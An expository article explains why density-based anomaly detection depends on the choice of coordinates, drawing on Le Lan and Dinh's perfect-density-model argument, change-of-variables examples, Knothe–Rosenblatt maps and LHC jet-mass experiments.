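# Why even a perfect density model cannot define what counts as an anomaly

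## What does it mean to call something anomalous because its density is low?

Anomaly detection means picking out observations that do not belong with the rest, such as a fraudulent payment, a damaged part on an assembly line, or a road scene unlike any in a self-driving car's training data. People who build detectors rarely have a good collection of anomalies, so they usually train on normal data alone. One common approach is to estimate the density of normal data across the space of possible observations, then flag any observation where that density is low. Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argued in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that this approach can fail even when the density estimate contains no error.

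### Density and probability

Take a sensor whose readings, when it works properly, follow the standard normal distribution: the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This is the nominal distribution, the probability distribution of the normal data, written $P$. ("Normal" has two meanings here, the everyday one and the name of the bell curve. Only "standard normal" refers to the curve.)

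The probability that a reading equals exactly 0, to infinitely many decimal places, is zero. The same holds for every other exact value. Only ranges have positive probability. The range from −0.01 to 0.01, for instance, has a probability of about 0.008, and dividing that by the width of the range, 0.02, gives about 0.4. That quotient is the density near 0: probability per unit of volume, where "volume" means length for a single number, area for a pair and so on. For the standard normal distribution the density is

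$$p(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-x^2/2},$$

which comes to 0.399 at 0, 0.054 at 2 and 0.004 at 3. A density is free to exceed 1. If readings fell evenly between 0 and 0.1, their density would be 10 everywhere in that interval. To get a probability back, one has to add up the density over a region $A$:

$$P(A) = \int_A p(x)\,dx.$$

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) point out in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that the density a neural network assigns to a single image becomes a probability only when integrated over a region. Machine-learning papers still call the logarithm of this density a "log-likelihood", which makes it easy to misread "low likelihood" as "unlikely".

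The distribution of photographs has no textbook formula like the one above, so it has to be learned from examples. Even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers. A deep generative model is a neural network that learns such a distribution, and several kinds can output a density for any image. Autoregressive models such as PixelCNN predict a probability for each pixel value from the values before it and multiply these probabilities together. Flow-based models learn an invertible function that maps each image to a point in a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian (the many-dimensional bell curve). They compute the density at that point and correct for how much the function stretched or squeezed the space. Variational autoencoders model the image using hidden variables and give an approximate density.

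Training raises the model's average log-density on the training images. Nalisnick and colleagues justify this by showing that, apart from a constant, it amounts to reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution $p$ and the model, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two are equal. With unlimited data, a flexible enough network and training that always succeeds, the model would equal $p$, making it a perfect density model.

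### Bishop's rule and the people who wanted it

Using density to flag unusual inputs goes back at least to *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994). Bishop noted that companies hesitated to use neural networks because nobody could show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. Inputs that differed greatly from the training data were an important source of error, so he tested a numerical measure of novelty on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines.

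A classifier's confidence does not reliably identify anomalies, and a calculation in Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, suggests why. For two classes with bell-shaped distributions of equal width, the probability of class 1 given the input $x$ is $1/(1+e^{-a})$, where $a$ is a linear function of $x$. If class 1 is centered at +1 and the other class at −1, both have a standard deviation of 1, and they are equally common, then $a = 2x$. An input of 0 gets a probability of 0.5 for class 1, as it should, because it is equally far from both centers. An input of 10 gets a probability within about two billionths of 1, even though it lies nine standard deviations from the nearer class. The confidence is high because class 1 fits much better than the other class, although both fit very badly. The density reflects this poor fit, falling from about 0.23 at $x = 1$ to about $5 \times 10^{-19}$ at $x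 = 10$.

So the natural remedy is to refuse a prediction wherever the density is low, on the grounds that the classifier probably saw too few examples there to be worth trusting. As Le Lan and Dinh describe Bishop's method, it needs only a threshold $\lambda$:

$$\text{flag } x \text{ if } p(x) \le \lambda, \qquad \text{where } P\big(p(X) > \lambda\big) = 0.95.$$

This is density scoring. The 95% is a convention, and a user who can tolerate fewer false alarms might choose 99%. For the sensor, $\lambda$ is about 0.058, and the detector flags every reading above 1.96 or below $-1.96$. With a learned model, one can compute the densities of many normal examples and set the threshold so that 5% of them fall below it.

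The rule is still in common use, often in logarithmic form. *Anomaly Detection and Generation with Diffusion Models* (2025), a survey, gives the anomaly score as $-\log p(x)$. Hyndman, Kandanaarachchi and Turner (2026), in *When lookout sees crackle*, call the same quantity the surprisal. They count an observation as anomalous if the probability that a new draw from the distribution has an equal or lower density is below some small $\alpha$. Taking logarithms doesn't change the ranking of the points, so these are all versions of the same rule.

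The stakes are higher in AI safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a cleaning robot that was trained on factory floors and now works in an office. It may use harsh chemicals that were fine in the factory, or try to wash a pet with soap because it has never seen one before. The researchers worry more about the robot being confident in its mistakes than about the mistakes themselves. A medical classifier could be so sure of a wrong diagnosis that nobody sends the case to a human, and a safety check that itself relies on machine learning could fail silently. They want a system that often performs well on new data and knows when it is performing badly, ideally with statistical assurances about how often it will fail. They name anomaly detection among the fields that might help.

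They also point out that a developer typically has plenty of labelled data during training but little or none once the system is in use. This is a large part of density scoring's appeal, because it needs no examples of what might go wrong. Since 2017 much of this work has been called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means deciding whether a single input came from some distribution other than the nominal one. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the standard example of a driving system that hands control back to the driver when it meets an unfamiliar scene. Safety is still a motive for this work. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), for example, matches causes of shift between training and use with particular safety problems.

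The rule computes something slightly different from what these people want. Hyndman and colleagues write that an anomaly has "no broadly accepted definition", but one classic definition they quote, from Hawkins in 1980, is an observation so deviant that one suspects a different mechanism produced it. That definition involves a second mechanism, while the density $p$ describes only the first. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) illustrates the difference with a detector for pictures of cats, for which a dog comes from a different source, while a LaPerm is a cat of a rare breed. The review uses one word for both because the methods for finding them are essentially the same, but the difference matters much more for a safety monitor.

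### Keeping 95% does not pick a rule

It is tempting to think that the 95% does most of the work in Bishop's rule. Normal data should mostly pass, a few rare cases should not, and the percentage says how many. But Le Lan and Dinh point out that infinitely many regions contain 95% of any such distribution, and they draw several for the standard normal. Here are three ways to discard 5% of the sensor's normal readings:

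- flag both tails, beyond 1.96 on either side;
- flag the upper tail alone, above 1.645;
- flag the middle, within about 0.063 of zero.

The last one flags the most typical-looking readings. Whether that is perverse depends on how sensors break. Suppose one faulty sensor has drifted upwards, so that its readings centre on 3 but still have a standard deviation of 1. Another has jammed and returns only values within 0.05 of zero.

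| Readings flagged | Working sensor | Drifted sensor | Jammed sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond 1.96 on either side | 5% | 85% | 0% |
| Above 1.645 | 5% | 91% | 0% |
| Within 0.063 of zero | 5% | under 0.1% | 100% |

All three detectors raise the same number of false alarms. Flagging only the upper tail works best against upward drift, because it uses none of its 5% of false alarms on low readings, but it would miss nearly everything if the sensor drifted down to −3. Density scoring works fairly well for drift in either direction and is useless against jamming. An engineer who knows how these sensors fail can choose sensibly among the three, or combine them, but the bell curve alone gives no reason to choose any of them.

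A reading near 3 is rarer than a reading near 0 if one compares ranges of equal width. The probability of a reading within 0.01 of zero is about 0.008, and within 0.01 of 3 it is about 0.00009. This doesn't settle the matter, because the two tails together are exactly as probable as the narrow middle band. Each contains 5% of the probability, but the band is only about 0.125 long, while the tails extend to infinity.

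Density scoring therefore adds an assumption to the 95%, and *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* states it explicitly. The points above the density threshold form the smallest region, in ordinary volume, that holds the required probability. For the sensor, any other region that holds exactly 95% must leave out some readings between −1.96 and 1.96 and include readings from the tails with the same total probability. The density is above 0.058 for the readings left out and below 0.058 for those added, so the added readings cover more length and the region is larger.

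Choosing the smallest region makes sense if normal data cluster together while anomalies could appear anywhere. The review calls the first condition the concentration assumption, and *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) notes that many classic detectors implicitly treat anomalies as uniformly distributed. This is often a reasonable guess, though it roughly fits the drifting sensor and not the jammed one. But it is still a guess about anomalies and about what counts as a small region, and the probabilities of normal data determine neither.

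### Estimation and definition

Density scoring can therefore go wrong for two unrelated reasons. The first is estimation error, where the model's density differs from the true one because there was too little data, the network was too limited or training failed. The second is a problem of definition, because the points where the true density is low may not be the ones the user wanted to catch. More data and larger networks can reduce estimation error, but they don't help with the jammed sensor, because we already know the density of its normal readings exactly.

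An experiment with a real model tests both the model's density estimates and the definition of an anomaly as a low-density point, so it is easy to confuse a failure of one with a failure of the other. Nalisnick and colleagues found that image models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers, but that result alone could not show whether the estimates or the definition had failed. According to Le Lan and Dinh, much of the later work looked for the cause in the models' errors or in the strange geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

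Le Lan and Dinh instead assume a perfect density model in their article in the journal *Entropy*, which follows Le Lan's talk of the same title at a 2020 workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. No engineer will ever have such a model, but assuming one removes estimation from the argument. If the detector still picks the wrong points, a better fit cannot fix the problem. They also assume that the true density is above zero throughout the space of possible inputs, so the detector cannot identify an anomaly by its having zero density. The word "guarantee" in their title matters too, because density scoring catches the drifted sensor well enough, but a guarantee would have to cover cases like the jammed one.

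At least one reference work now distinguishes the two problems. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review for particle physicists, warns that training by likelihood behaves badly in high dimensions, which is an estimation problem. It adds that even perfect density estimation cannot guarantee good anomaly detection.

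## How does a change of coordinates change which points look rare?

Density scoring keeps the smallest region that holds 95% of the probability and flags everything outside it. But the size of a region depends on the coordinates, the numbers that describe an object. An engineer can record a machine's noise in decibels or as sound power in watts, and can calculate either figure from the other. Coordinates linked by an invertible map like this are equivalent, in that they carry the same information. One decibel covers a tiny range of watts for a quiet machine and a large range for a loud one, so switching units changes the probability density by a factor that depends on how loud the machine is.

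### The change-of-variables formula

Let $x$ be a coordinate with density $p_X$, and let $z = f(x)$ be a new coordinate, where $f$ is smooth and always increasing. A short interval from $x$ to $x + dx$ has a probability of about $p_X(x)\,dx$. The function $f$ carries it to an interval that starts at $f(x)$ and has a length of about $f'(x)\,dx$, where $f'$ is the slope of $f$. An observation falls in the second interval exactly when it falls in the first, so both have the same probability:

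$$p_Z(f(x))\, f'(x)\,dx = p_X(x)\,dx.$$

Dividing by the new length gives the formula:

$$p_Z(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}.$$

The absolute value is needed because decreasing functions have negative slope, while lengths are positive. The result can also be derived without approximate lengths. For an increasing $f$, the probability that $Z$ is at most $f(x)$ equals the probability that $X$ is at most $x$, and differentiating both sides with respect to $x$ gives the formula. Intuitively, as Le Lan and Dinh describe, density rises where a map brings points closer together and falls where it spreads them apart.

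With several coordinates, volume takes the place of length. Close to any point, a smooth map acts almost like a linear one, turning a tiny cube into a tiny slanted box. The Jacobian determinant is the factor by which the volume changes. To calculate it, one arranges the slopes of every new coordinate with respect to every old one in a square matrix, $J_f(x)$, and takes the determinant:

$$p_Z(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|\det J_f(x)|}.$$

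Le Lan and Dinh illustrate this with a bell curve in three dimensions. In ordinary Cartesian coordinates, its density is highest at the centre. Each point can also be described by its distance $r$ from the centre and two angles, the first of which, $\phi$, is measured from a fixed axis. The formula then multiplies the old density by $r^2 \sin\phi$, so although the points haven't moved, the new density shrinks to zero towards the centre and peaks at a distance of $\sqrt{2}$. This happens because a thin shell near the centre contains much less space than an equally thin shell further out, but in the new coordinates the two shells have the same size.

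### Linear and non-linear maps

For a linear map such as $z = 2x + 5$, the slope is 2 everywhere, so every density halves and the points keep their order by density. The same is true of any invertible linear map in many dimensions, including rotations and changes of unit, because its Jacobian determinant is the same at every point. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues, 2022) points out that this includes standardization, the common practice of subtracting the mean from the data and dividing by the standard deviation.

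Even a linear map can break a detector with a fixed density threshold. For the sensor with standard normal readings, the threshold was about 0.058. Recording the readings in thousandths of the old unit divides every density by 1,000. The highest density is then about 0.0004, so a detector with the old threshold flags everything. Resetting the threshold so that 5% of normal readings fall below it solves this problem.

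A non-linear map can change which points look rare, because its Jacobian determinant can vary from point to point. It may divide the density at one point by 2 and at another by 200. Two points swap ranks if the map divides the higher density by a factor that is larger than the lower point's factor by more than the ratio of their original densities. Some non-linear maps still preserve the order. For example, replacing $(x_1, x_2)$ with $(x_1, x_2 + x_1^2)$ preserves every area and therefore the density at every point.

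### One distribution in three coordinate systems

Suppose dust settles evenly on a disc of radius 1, and let $x$ be the distance of a speck from the centre. The specks within distance $x$ cover a share $x^2$ of the disc, so the probability of a distance of at most $x$ is $x^2$. Its slope is the density:

$$p(x) = 2x \quad \text{for } 0 < x < 1.$$

Density scoring on $x$ treats specks near the centre as the anomalies. The cutoff $t$ that flags 5% of all specks satisfies $t^2 = 0.05$, so every speck with $x$ below 0.224 is flagged.

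We can now describe each speck by $z = x^2$, the share of the disc that lies closer to the centre than the speck does. The slope of this map is $2x$, so dividing the old density, also $2x$, by the slope gives a new density of $2x / 2x = 1$. Because this density is the same for every speck, density scoring has no basis for flagging one rather than another.

Finally take $z = x^4$. The slope is $4x^3$, so the density is

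$$\frac{2x}{4x^3} = \frac{1}{2x^2},$$

which falls as $x$ grows. The ranking has reversed, and specks at the edge are now the anomalies. The rule flags 5% of them when $1 - t^2 = 0.05$, which means every speck with $x$ above 0.975.

| Distance from the centre, $x$ | Density in $x$ | Density in $x^2$ | Density in $x^4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.62 |
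| 0.99 | 1.98 | 1 | 0.51 |

A single interval shows where the figure of 50 comes from. About 0.2% of specks lie between 0.1 and 0.11 from the centre. In the fourth-power coordinate, that interval runs from 0.0001 to about 0.000146. Dividing the probability by this small length gives an average density of about 45.

The effect depends on the power of $x$. For $z = x^k$ the density is $(2/k)\,x^{2-k}$, so the original ranking stays the same for any positive $k$ below 2, all points have equal density at $k = 2$, and the ranking reverses for $k$ above 2. All of these maps are increasing, so they keep the specks in the same order from the centre to the edge.

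Even distance, which may seem a more natural coordinate than its fourth power, makes the centre look rare only because there is less of the disc there. The dust fell evenly, so no speck landed anywhere unusual.

### The sensor on an exponential scale

Something similar happens with more ordinary data. Many familiar scales are non-linear functions of a physical quantity: decibels are one example, and pH is minus the logarithm of acidity. Suppose the sensor's reading $x$ is minus a logarithm of this kind, and a second engineer prefers to work with the underlying quantity, $y = e^{-x}$. The slope of this map has size $e^{-x}$, so the formula multiplies the old density by $e^{x}$:

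$$p_Y(e^{-x}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-x^2/2 + x} = \sqrt{e}\; p_X(x - 1).$$

The new density, plotted against the original reading, is a taller copy of the same bell curve with its peak at 1. A reading of 2 now has the same density as a reading of 0, although in the original coordinates its density was about one-seventh as high. Kasieczka and colleagues plot the same map, and in their plot the readings above 1 move from low density to high density.

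When the threshold is set to flag 5% of normal readings, the first engineer's detector flags readings below −1.96 or above 1.96, and the second engineer's flags readings below −1.65 or above 3.65. The drifted sensor from the earlier table sets off the first detector 85% of the time and the second only 26% of the time. A third engineer who records $e^{x}$ instead gets a detector that flags readings above 1.65 or below −3.65, which is nearly identical to flagging only the upper tail. It catches the drifted sensor 91% of the time. So an engineer who relies on density scoring to set the rule still chooses a rule by choosing a scale, probably without noticing.

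A change of coordinates can move a single point from the highest density to the lowest. Amram, Letizia and Kuusela (2026) give an example in *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning*, a review of methods for finding unexpected particles. They take a quantity $y$ whose density is proportional to $e^{-ky}$ and write it as $y = z^2$, so the density of $z$ is proportional to $z\,e^{-kz^2}$. If $y$ is read as a particle's kinetic energy, then $z$ is its speed, in suitable units. A particle at rest therefore has the highest density in terms of energy and a density of zero in terms of speed. Amram et al. conclude that the choice of representation and any preprocessing determine which anomalies the method can find.

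Machine-learning researchers who still favour densities accept this point. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show a simple increasing map that reverses which of two points has the higher density, and they call density-based detection "inherently space-dependent". They therefore look for a better space than pixels and estimate densities on the internal features of an image classifier.

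Bayesian statisticians often summarise what they know about an unknown parameter with a highest-density region, the same kind of region that density scoring treats as normal. *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) warns that after a nonlinear change of coordinates, such a region is generally no longer a highest-density region. It adds that lying outside the region is not enough reason to reject a value. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026), a thesis on fitting scientific simulators to data, lists a similar dependence on coordinates as a limitation of a standard check on such regions.

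*Tree based credible set estimation* (2020) attributes the problem to using ordinary volume to decide which region is smallest. It describes a remedy, proposed by Rousseau and Robert in 2005, that replaces ordinary volume with a measure based on how strongly the distribution of the data depends on the parameter. This measure changes along with the coordinates, so the region is the same whichever coordinates are used. The remedy works for parameters because a statistical model links them to data, but the sensor's readings are themselves the data and come with no such model.

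### Why a fixed percentage does not help

An invertible map does not change the probability of a set of outcomes. The specks within 0.224 of the centre make up 5% of the dust whether one records $x$, $x^2$ or $x^4$. The blog post *Anomaly Detection and Invertible Reparameterizations* notes that one could therefore define an anomaly as any set of outcomes with a small enough total probability, and the definition would be the same in all coordinates. But many sets qualify, and the definition gives no way to choose among them.

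Kasieczka and colleagues discuss whether a relative threshold would be safer than a fixed one. They choose a cut-off $c$ so that a fraction $q$ of the values of $x$ lie above it. An increasing map $f$ moves the cut-off for that fraction to $f(c)$, so the selected events stay the same. A decreasing map, such as $f(x) = -x$, swaps the upper and lower ends, so the selection changes.

This is correct for quantiles of the variable $x$, but density scoring uses quantiles of the density, and an increasing map of $x$ can change which points fall below a given density quantile. The distance of a speck and its fourth power are increasing functions of each other, yet the two detectors each flag exactly 5% of the specks and have no flagged speck in common. Kasieczka and colleagues themselves call the relative threshold more robust but "still sensitive" to coordinates.

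An engineer could keep the same points flagged through every change of coordinates by calculating the density once, in the first coordinates, and reusing each point's score. Which points are flagged would still depend on those first coordinates, which somebody had to choose.

### What happens to trained detectors

Kasieczka and colleagues also tested how much this matters for detectors that learn from data. Their interest comes from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), where physicists search for new particles among huge numbers of collisions that known processes explain. Physicists call those ordinary collisions "background" (the normal data) and the events from a new particle "signal" (the anomalies).

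The first test used artificial data. Each ordinary event consisted of two independent numbers drawn from the standard normal distribution. Each signal event also consisted of two numbers with a standard deviation of 1, but their mean was 1 instead of 0. The researchers then applied each of two maps to both numbers.

One was the cumulative distribution function (CDF) of the standard normal, which replaces a value with the probability of drawing a lower one. After this map the ordinary values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their density is 1 everywhere and can no longer be used to locate the signal. Someone who already knows where to look can still detect the signal, since about 26% of signal values lie above 0.95, compared with 5% of ordinary ones.

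The other map was $\tanh(x + 2)$, which squeezes large values together just below 1. In these coordinates, the density of ordinary values is about 5.6 at their mean, $x = 0$, and about 25 at the signal's mean, $x = 1$, so the signal tends to land where ordinary events look most common.

A common measure of a detector's success is its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random anomaly as more anomalous than a random normal point, where guessing gives 0.5. In the original coordinates, a perfect density model has an AUROC of about 0.70, calculated from the exact densities. After the CDF map, every event has the same density, so the AUROC is 0.5.

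The researchers trained three detectors in each coordinate system. The first was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input, here from two numbers to one, and then tries to reconstruct it. It learned only from ordinary events, and its anomaly score was the squared reconstruction error, on the theory that it would reconstruct unfamiliar events badly. The second was a normalizing flow, a density model of the kind described earlier. It also learned only from ordinary events, and its score was minus the density.

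The third was a weakly supervised classifier. It learned to distinguish a sample of purely ordinary events from a mixed sample in which 10% of the events were signal, without being told which ones. Amram and colleagues explain that this can work because, if the ordinary events in both samples follow the same distribution, the signal is the only real difference between the samples, so the classifier has to learn what the signal looks like.

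The autoencoder and the flow did reasonably well in the original coordinates. Both failed after the CDF map, and after the tanh map they systematically discarded signal events, which is worse than guessing. The classifier performed equally well in all three coordinate systems because it estimates a ratio of two densities, and any change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels.

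This comparison is not quite fair, because the classifier had access to anomalies in training and the other two methods didn't. According to Amram and colleagues, such a classifier will probably learn random differences between the samples if the mixed one contains no signal. The comparison is still useful for the narrower question of how a change of coordinates affects each method.

### Jet masses and their logarithms

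Kasieczka and colleagues describe their artificial maps as contrived to show the most extreme cases. Their second test used a preprocessing step that physicists use in practice, along with simulated collisions from the LHC Olympics, a public challenge in anomaly detection. In the ordinary events, two jets (narrow sprays of particles) fly out of the collision. In the signal events, a hypothetical particle with a mass of 3.5 TeV decays into two lighter ones with masses of 500 and 100 GeV, each of which produces a jet. (Particle physicists state masses in units of energy, and 1 TeV is 1,000 GeV.) The jet masses, $m_1$ and $m_2$, roughly match the masses of the two lighter particles, so they are useful for identifying the signal.

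Jet masses vary over a wide range, and physicists often take their logarithms before training a model. By the change-of-variables formula, the density becomes

$$\tilde p(\log m_1, \log m_2) = p(m_1, m_2)\, m_1 m_2.$$

Taking logarithms therefore raises the density of events with heavy jets relative to events with lighter ones. For example, one event might have jet masses of 500 and 100 GeV, and another 100 and 50 GeV. The product of the masses is ten times larger for the first event, so if its density is a fifth of the second's in terms of the masses, its density is twice the second's in terms of their logarithms.

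The researchers first used a normalizing flow on ordinary events only, to find the 1% most anomalous by mass and the 1% most anomalous by log-mass. Both lists came from the same events and the same two measurements, but they shared only about 20% of their events. Two random selections of this size would share about 1%, so the lists are related.

They then added the signal and measured how well each detector found it:

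| Detector | AUROC with masses | AUROC with log-masses |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing flow | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Autoencoder | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Weakly supervised classifier | 0.93 | 0.94 |

The flow got somewhat worse but was still clearly better than guessing. The autoencoder had been useful, but with log-masses it usually scored a random signal event as less anomalous than a random ordinary one. Kasieczka and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder's larger change has causes besides density, since the autoencoder estimates density only indirectly. Its score can change even under a linear map. If one records $m_1$ in GeV and leaves $m_2$ in TeV, errors in $m_1$ will dominate the squared error because the numbers are larger.

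Estimation error also complicates the results for the flow. Nobody has a formula for the density of simulated jets, so the researchers had to estimate it, and a flow may fit one set of coordinates better than another. This could account for some of the disagreement between the two lists and some of the drop from 0.77 to 0.70. The change-of-variables formula shows that even exact densities would rank the events differently, but we can't tell from the experiment how large the difference would be. The classifier's nearly constant score fits the theory, although it too is exactly invariant only in principle, because some coordinates may make the classifier easier to train.

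The researchers found similar but less dramatic effects with another pair of measurements, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, which describe how closely a jet resembles one spray or two merged ones. A physicist who wants as little preprocessing as possible might use both numbers directly. Another might follow common practice and replace $\tau_2$ with the ratio $\tau_2/\tau_1$, which multiplies the density by $\tau_1$, a factor that again differs from event to event. Both choices are sensible, and neither physicist would think they were deciding what counts as an anomaly.

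These maps were all either standard practice or simple textbook functions. Le Lan and Dinh go further and construct maps that give each point whatever density they want. Kasieczka and colleagues still value density-based searches as a complement to other methods. In the 2023 journal version of their paper, they recommend trying several coordinate systems and several detection methods for a given signal hypothesis. Following that advice requires at least a simulated signal, because with normal data alone there would be no way to choose among the lists of anomalies that different coordinate systems produce.

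## Can any point be given any density?

Taking the logarithm of a jet mass changes how events rank by density. Le Lan and Dinh asked how much someone could change the ranking deliberately if they knew the density of normal data exactly and could choose any continuous, invertible change of coordinates. They found that such a change can make all points equally dense or give each point almost any positive density. In two or more dimensions, it can also swap a typical point with a rare one without changing the overall distribution.

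### Making every point equally dense

The dust on the disc was a simple case of the first construction, because every speck had the same density in the coordinate $x^2$, which is the CDF of the distance $x$. Using the CDF as the coordinate gives a uniform density for any single number with a positive density. The change of coordinate divides the original density by the slope of the CDF, which is that same density, so the result is always 1.

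For several coordinates, Rosenblatt, in *Remarks on a Multivariate Transformation*, described the equivalent map in 1952. Knothe used the same idea in 1957 in work on convex shapes, and mathematicians now call it the Knothe–Rosenblatt map. It handles one coordinate at a time. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) explains the case of two coordinates by first splitting the density into two factors, one for the first number and one for the second number given the first:

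$$p(x_1, x_2) = p_1(x_1)\; p_2(x_2 \mid x_1).$$

Each factor has its own CDF, $F_1$ and $F_2$, and these supply the new coordinates:

$$z_1 = F_1(x_1), \qquad z_2 = F_2(x_2 \mid x_1).$$

$z_1$ is the share of normal observations with a lower first number. Among those with the same first number, $z_2$ is the share with a lower second number. Any further coordinate is defined the same way, among observations that match on all the earlier numbers. Each new coordinate lies between 0 and 1, so the map sends every observation into a square (or, in more dimensions, a cube).

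To find the new density, we need the Jacobian determinant. The matrix of slopes is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} p_1(x_1) & 0 \\ \partial F_2 / \partial x_1 & p_2(x_2 \mid x_1) \end{pmatrix}.$$

The upper-right entry is zero because $z_1$ does not depend on $x_2$. A matrix with only zeros above its diagonal is triangular, so its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries, and the lower-left entry does not affect it. Here the determinant is $p_1(x_1)\,p_2(x_2 \mid x_1)$, which is the original density. Dividing the original density by this determinant gives 1 at every point.

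Suppose two sensors monitor the same machine. Each gives standard normal readings, and the two are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.7, so they usually roughly agree. The pair of readings (2, 2) is a little high, but (2, −2) is very unusual, with a density nearly 60,000 times lower. The Knothe–Rosenblatt map sends the first pair to about (0.977, 0.800) and the second to about (0.977, 0.000001). Both have density 1 in the new coordinates, so they get the same density score.

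The square is as dense at the edge as in the middle, so a person who might still suspect the second pair because it lies almost on the edge would be using an extra rule about edges. The map also isn't unique. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) notes that it depends on the order of the coordinates.

The construction mainly requires that the density be positive throughout the set of possible observations and that this set be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the density were zero along an interval, the CDF would give every point in that interval the same value, so the map would not be invertible. Convexity rules out gaps of this kind along any line. appliedAI TransferLab's commentary on the paper adds the technical condition that the conditional CDFs must be differentiable.

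Statisticians often run the map backwards to turn uniform random numbers into draws from a complicated distribution. As appliedAI TransferLab shows, we can therefore turn any suitable distribution into any other by mapping the first to the cube and then applying the second's map in reverse. For example, we could describe each speck of dust by a coordinate that follows the standard normal distribution. Density scoring would then flag the 2.5% of specks closest to the centre and the 2.5% closest to the edge, whereas in the earlier coordinates it flagged only specks near the centre, only specks near the edge or no particular specks.

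Some of these maps leave the ranking of points by density unchanged. One is the Knothe–Rosenblatt map between two Gaussian distributions, which *Transport for Conditional Sampling* (2026) shows is a linear map plus a shift.

### Choosing the density of each point

The second construction, which Le Lan and Dinh call Proposition 1, starts from the density $s(x)$ that one would like each point $x$ to have. The function $s$ can be any continuous function that stays above some fixed positive number. Much as before, $p$ must be positive and continuous on a convex set.

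The new coordinates keep every number in $x = (x_1, \dots, x_D)$ except the last, which they replace with

$$z_D = \int_0^{x_D} \frac{p(x_1, \dots, x_{D-1}, t)}{s(x_1, \dots, x_{D-1}, t)}\, dt.$$

The proof again uses a triangular matrix. The first $D-1$ coordinates do not change, so each has a 1 on the diagonal. The slope of $z_D$ with respect to $x_D$ is the function inside the integral, $p(x)/s(x)$. The Jacobian determinant is therefore $p(x)/s(x)$, and the new density is

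$$p(x) \div \frac{p(x)}{s(x)} = s(x).$$

The map stretches space where the density is higher than desired and squeezes it where the density is too low. Because $p/s$ is positive, $z_D$ always increases with $x_D$, so the map is invertible. The lower bound on $s$ keeps the integral finite. For instance, if $s$ is never below 0.01, $p/s$ is never more than $100p$.

The disc, where $p(x) = 2x$, provides a quick check. If we ask for $s(x) = 1/(2x^2)$, the formula gives

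$$z = \int_0^x 2t \cdot 2t^2\, dt = \int_0^x 4t^3\, dt = x^4,$$

which is the fourth-power coordinate that produced this density in the first place.

The new density $s$ automatically integrates to 1 over the new space. A small piece of the old space with volume $dx$ has volume $(p/s)\,dx$ in the new one, and multiplying by $s$ gives back its old probability, $p\,dx$. These probabilities add up to 1. The integral of $s$ over the old space is not a total probability, so it need not be 1, and for the disc it is infinite. The volume of the new space depends on the choice of $s$. For example, if the density is 10 everywhere, the new space has a volume of one-tenth.

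We can now reverse a ranking by choosing $s = 1/p$, as long as $p$ has a maximum, so that the least dense points become the densest. For a single sensor with standard normal readings, the required transformation is a constant multiple of the error function, $\operatorname{erf}(x)$, an S-shaped curve available in most mathematical software. If an engineer records $\operatorname{erf}(x)$ instead of $x$ and sets density scoring to flag 5% of normal readings, it flags the readings within 0.063 of zero. This is the detector that caught the jammed sensor every time and almost never caught the drifted one.

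Le Lan and Dinh use the proposition to make density scoring fail completely. Suppose we know which points are truly normal and which are anomalous. We choose any ball of normal points whose total probability is less than one half, because a detector is supposed to pass most normal data. The proposition lets us set the density to 0.1 inside the ball and 1 outside, with a little smoothing at the boundary because $s$ must be continuous. With a matching threshold, density scoring then flags the ball and passes everything else, including every true anomaly.

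For the single sensor, the "ball" could be the band between 0.5 and 0.65, which contains about 5% of the readings. The new coordinate follows the CDF but rises ten times as fast across this band. The band then takes up about a third of the new scale but still holds only 5% of the probability, so it has the lowest density. The detector raises an alarm at an unremarkable reading of 0.6 but not at a reading of 9.

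The same method works for any region $R$ that holds 5% of the probability and includes its own boundary. The target density is 1 in $R$ and rises with distance from $R$, up to a maximum of 2. Density scoring with a threshold of 1 then flags exactly $R$. So every rule for discarding 5% of normal data, sensible or not, is density scoring in some coordinate system. The instruction to "flag the low-density points" does not exclude any of these rules until someone fixes the coordinates.

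There is therefore also a coordinate system in which the anomalies have low density. But building it requires choosing an $s$ that is low where the anomalies are, and Le Lan and Dinh point out that this takes knowledge that the normal data do not supply. Someone with that knowledge could flag the anomalous region directly.

Only one coordinate has to change. In a small colour image with 3,072 numbers, the other 3,071 can stay as they were, although the new value of the last one depends on all of them. Le Lan and Dinh argue that better features don't remove the problem. Even if a network has reduced each image to a few meaningful quantities, such as the size and colour of an object, and discarded all irrelevant detail, one can rescale those quantities in the same way. Good features may make density scoring work better in practice, but one still has to justify the scale on which each feature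 is measured.

### Swapping two points without changing the distribution

One could object that these maps work by producing odd distributions. We could rule them out by requiring the new coordinates to follow a fixed, familiar distribution, such as the standard bell curve in many dimensions, as flow-based models already aim to do. If everyone has to use the same distribution, perhaps its centre and tails will at least mean something.

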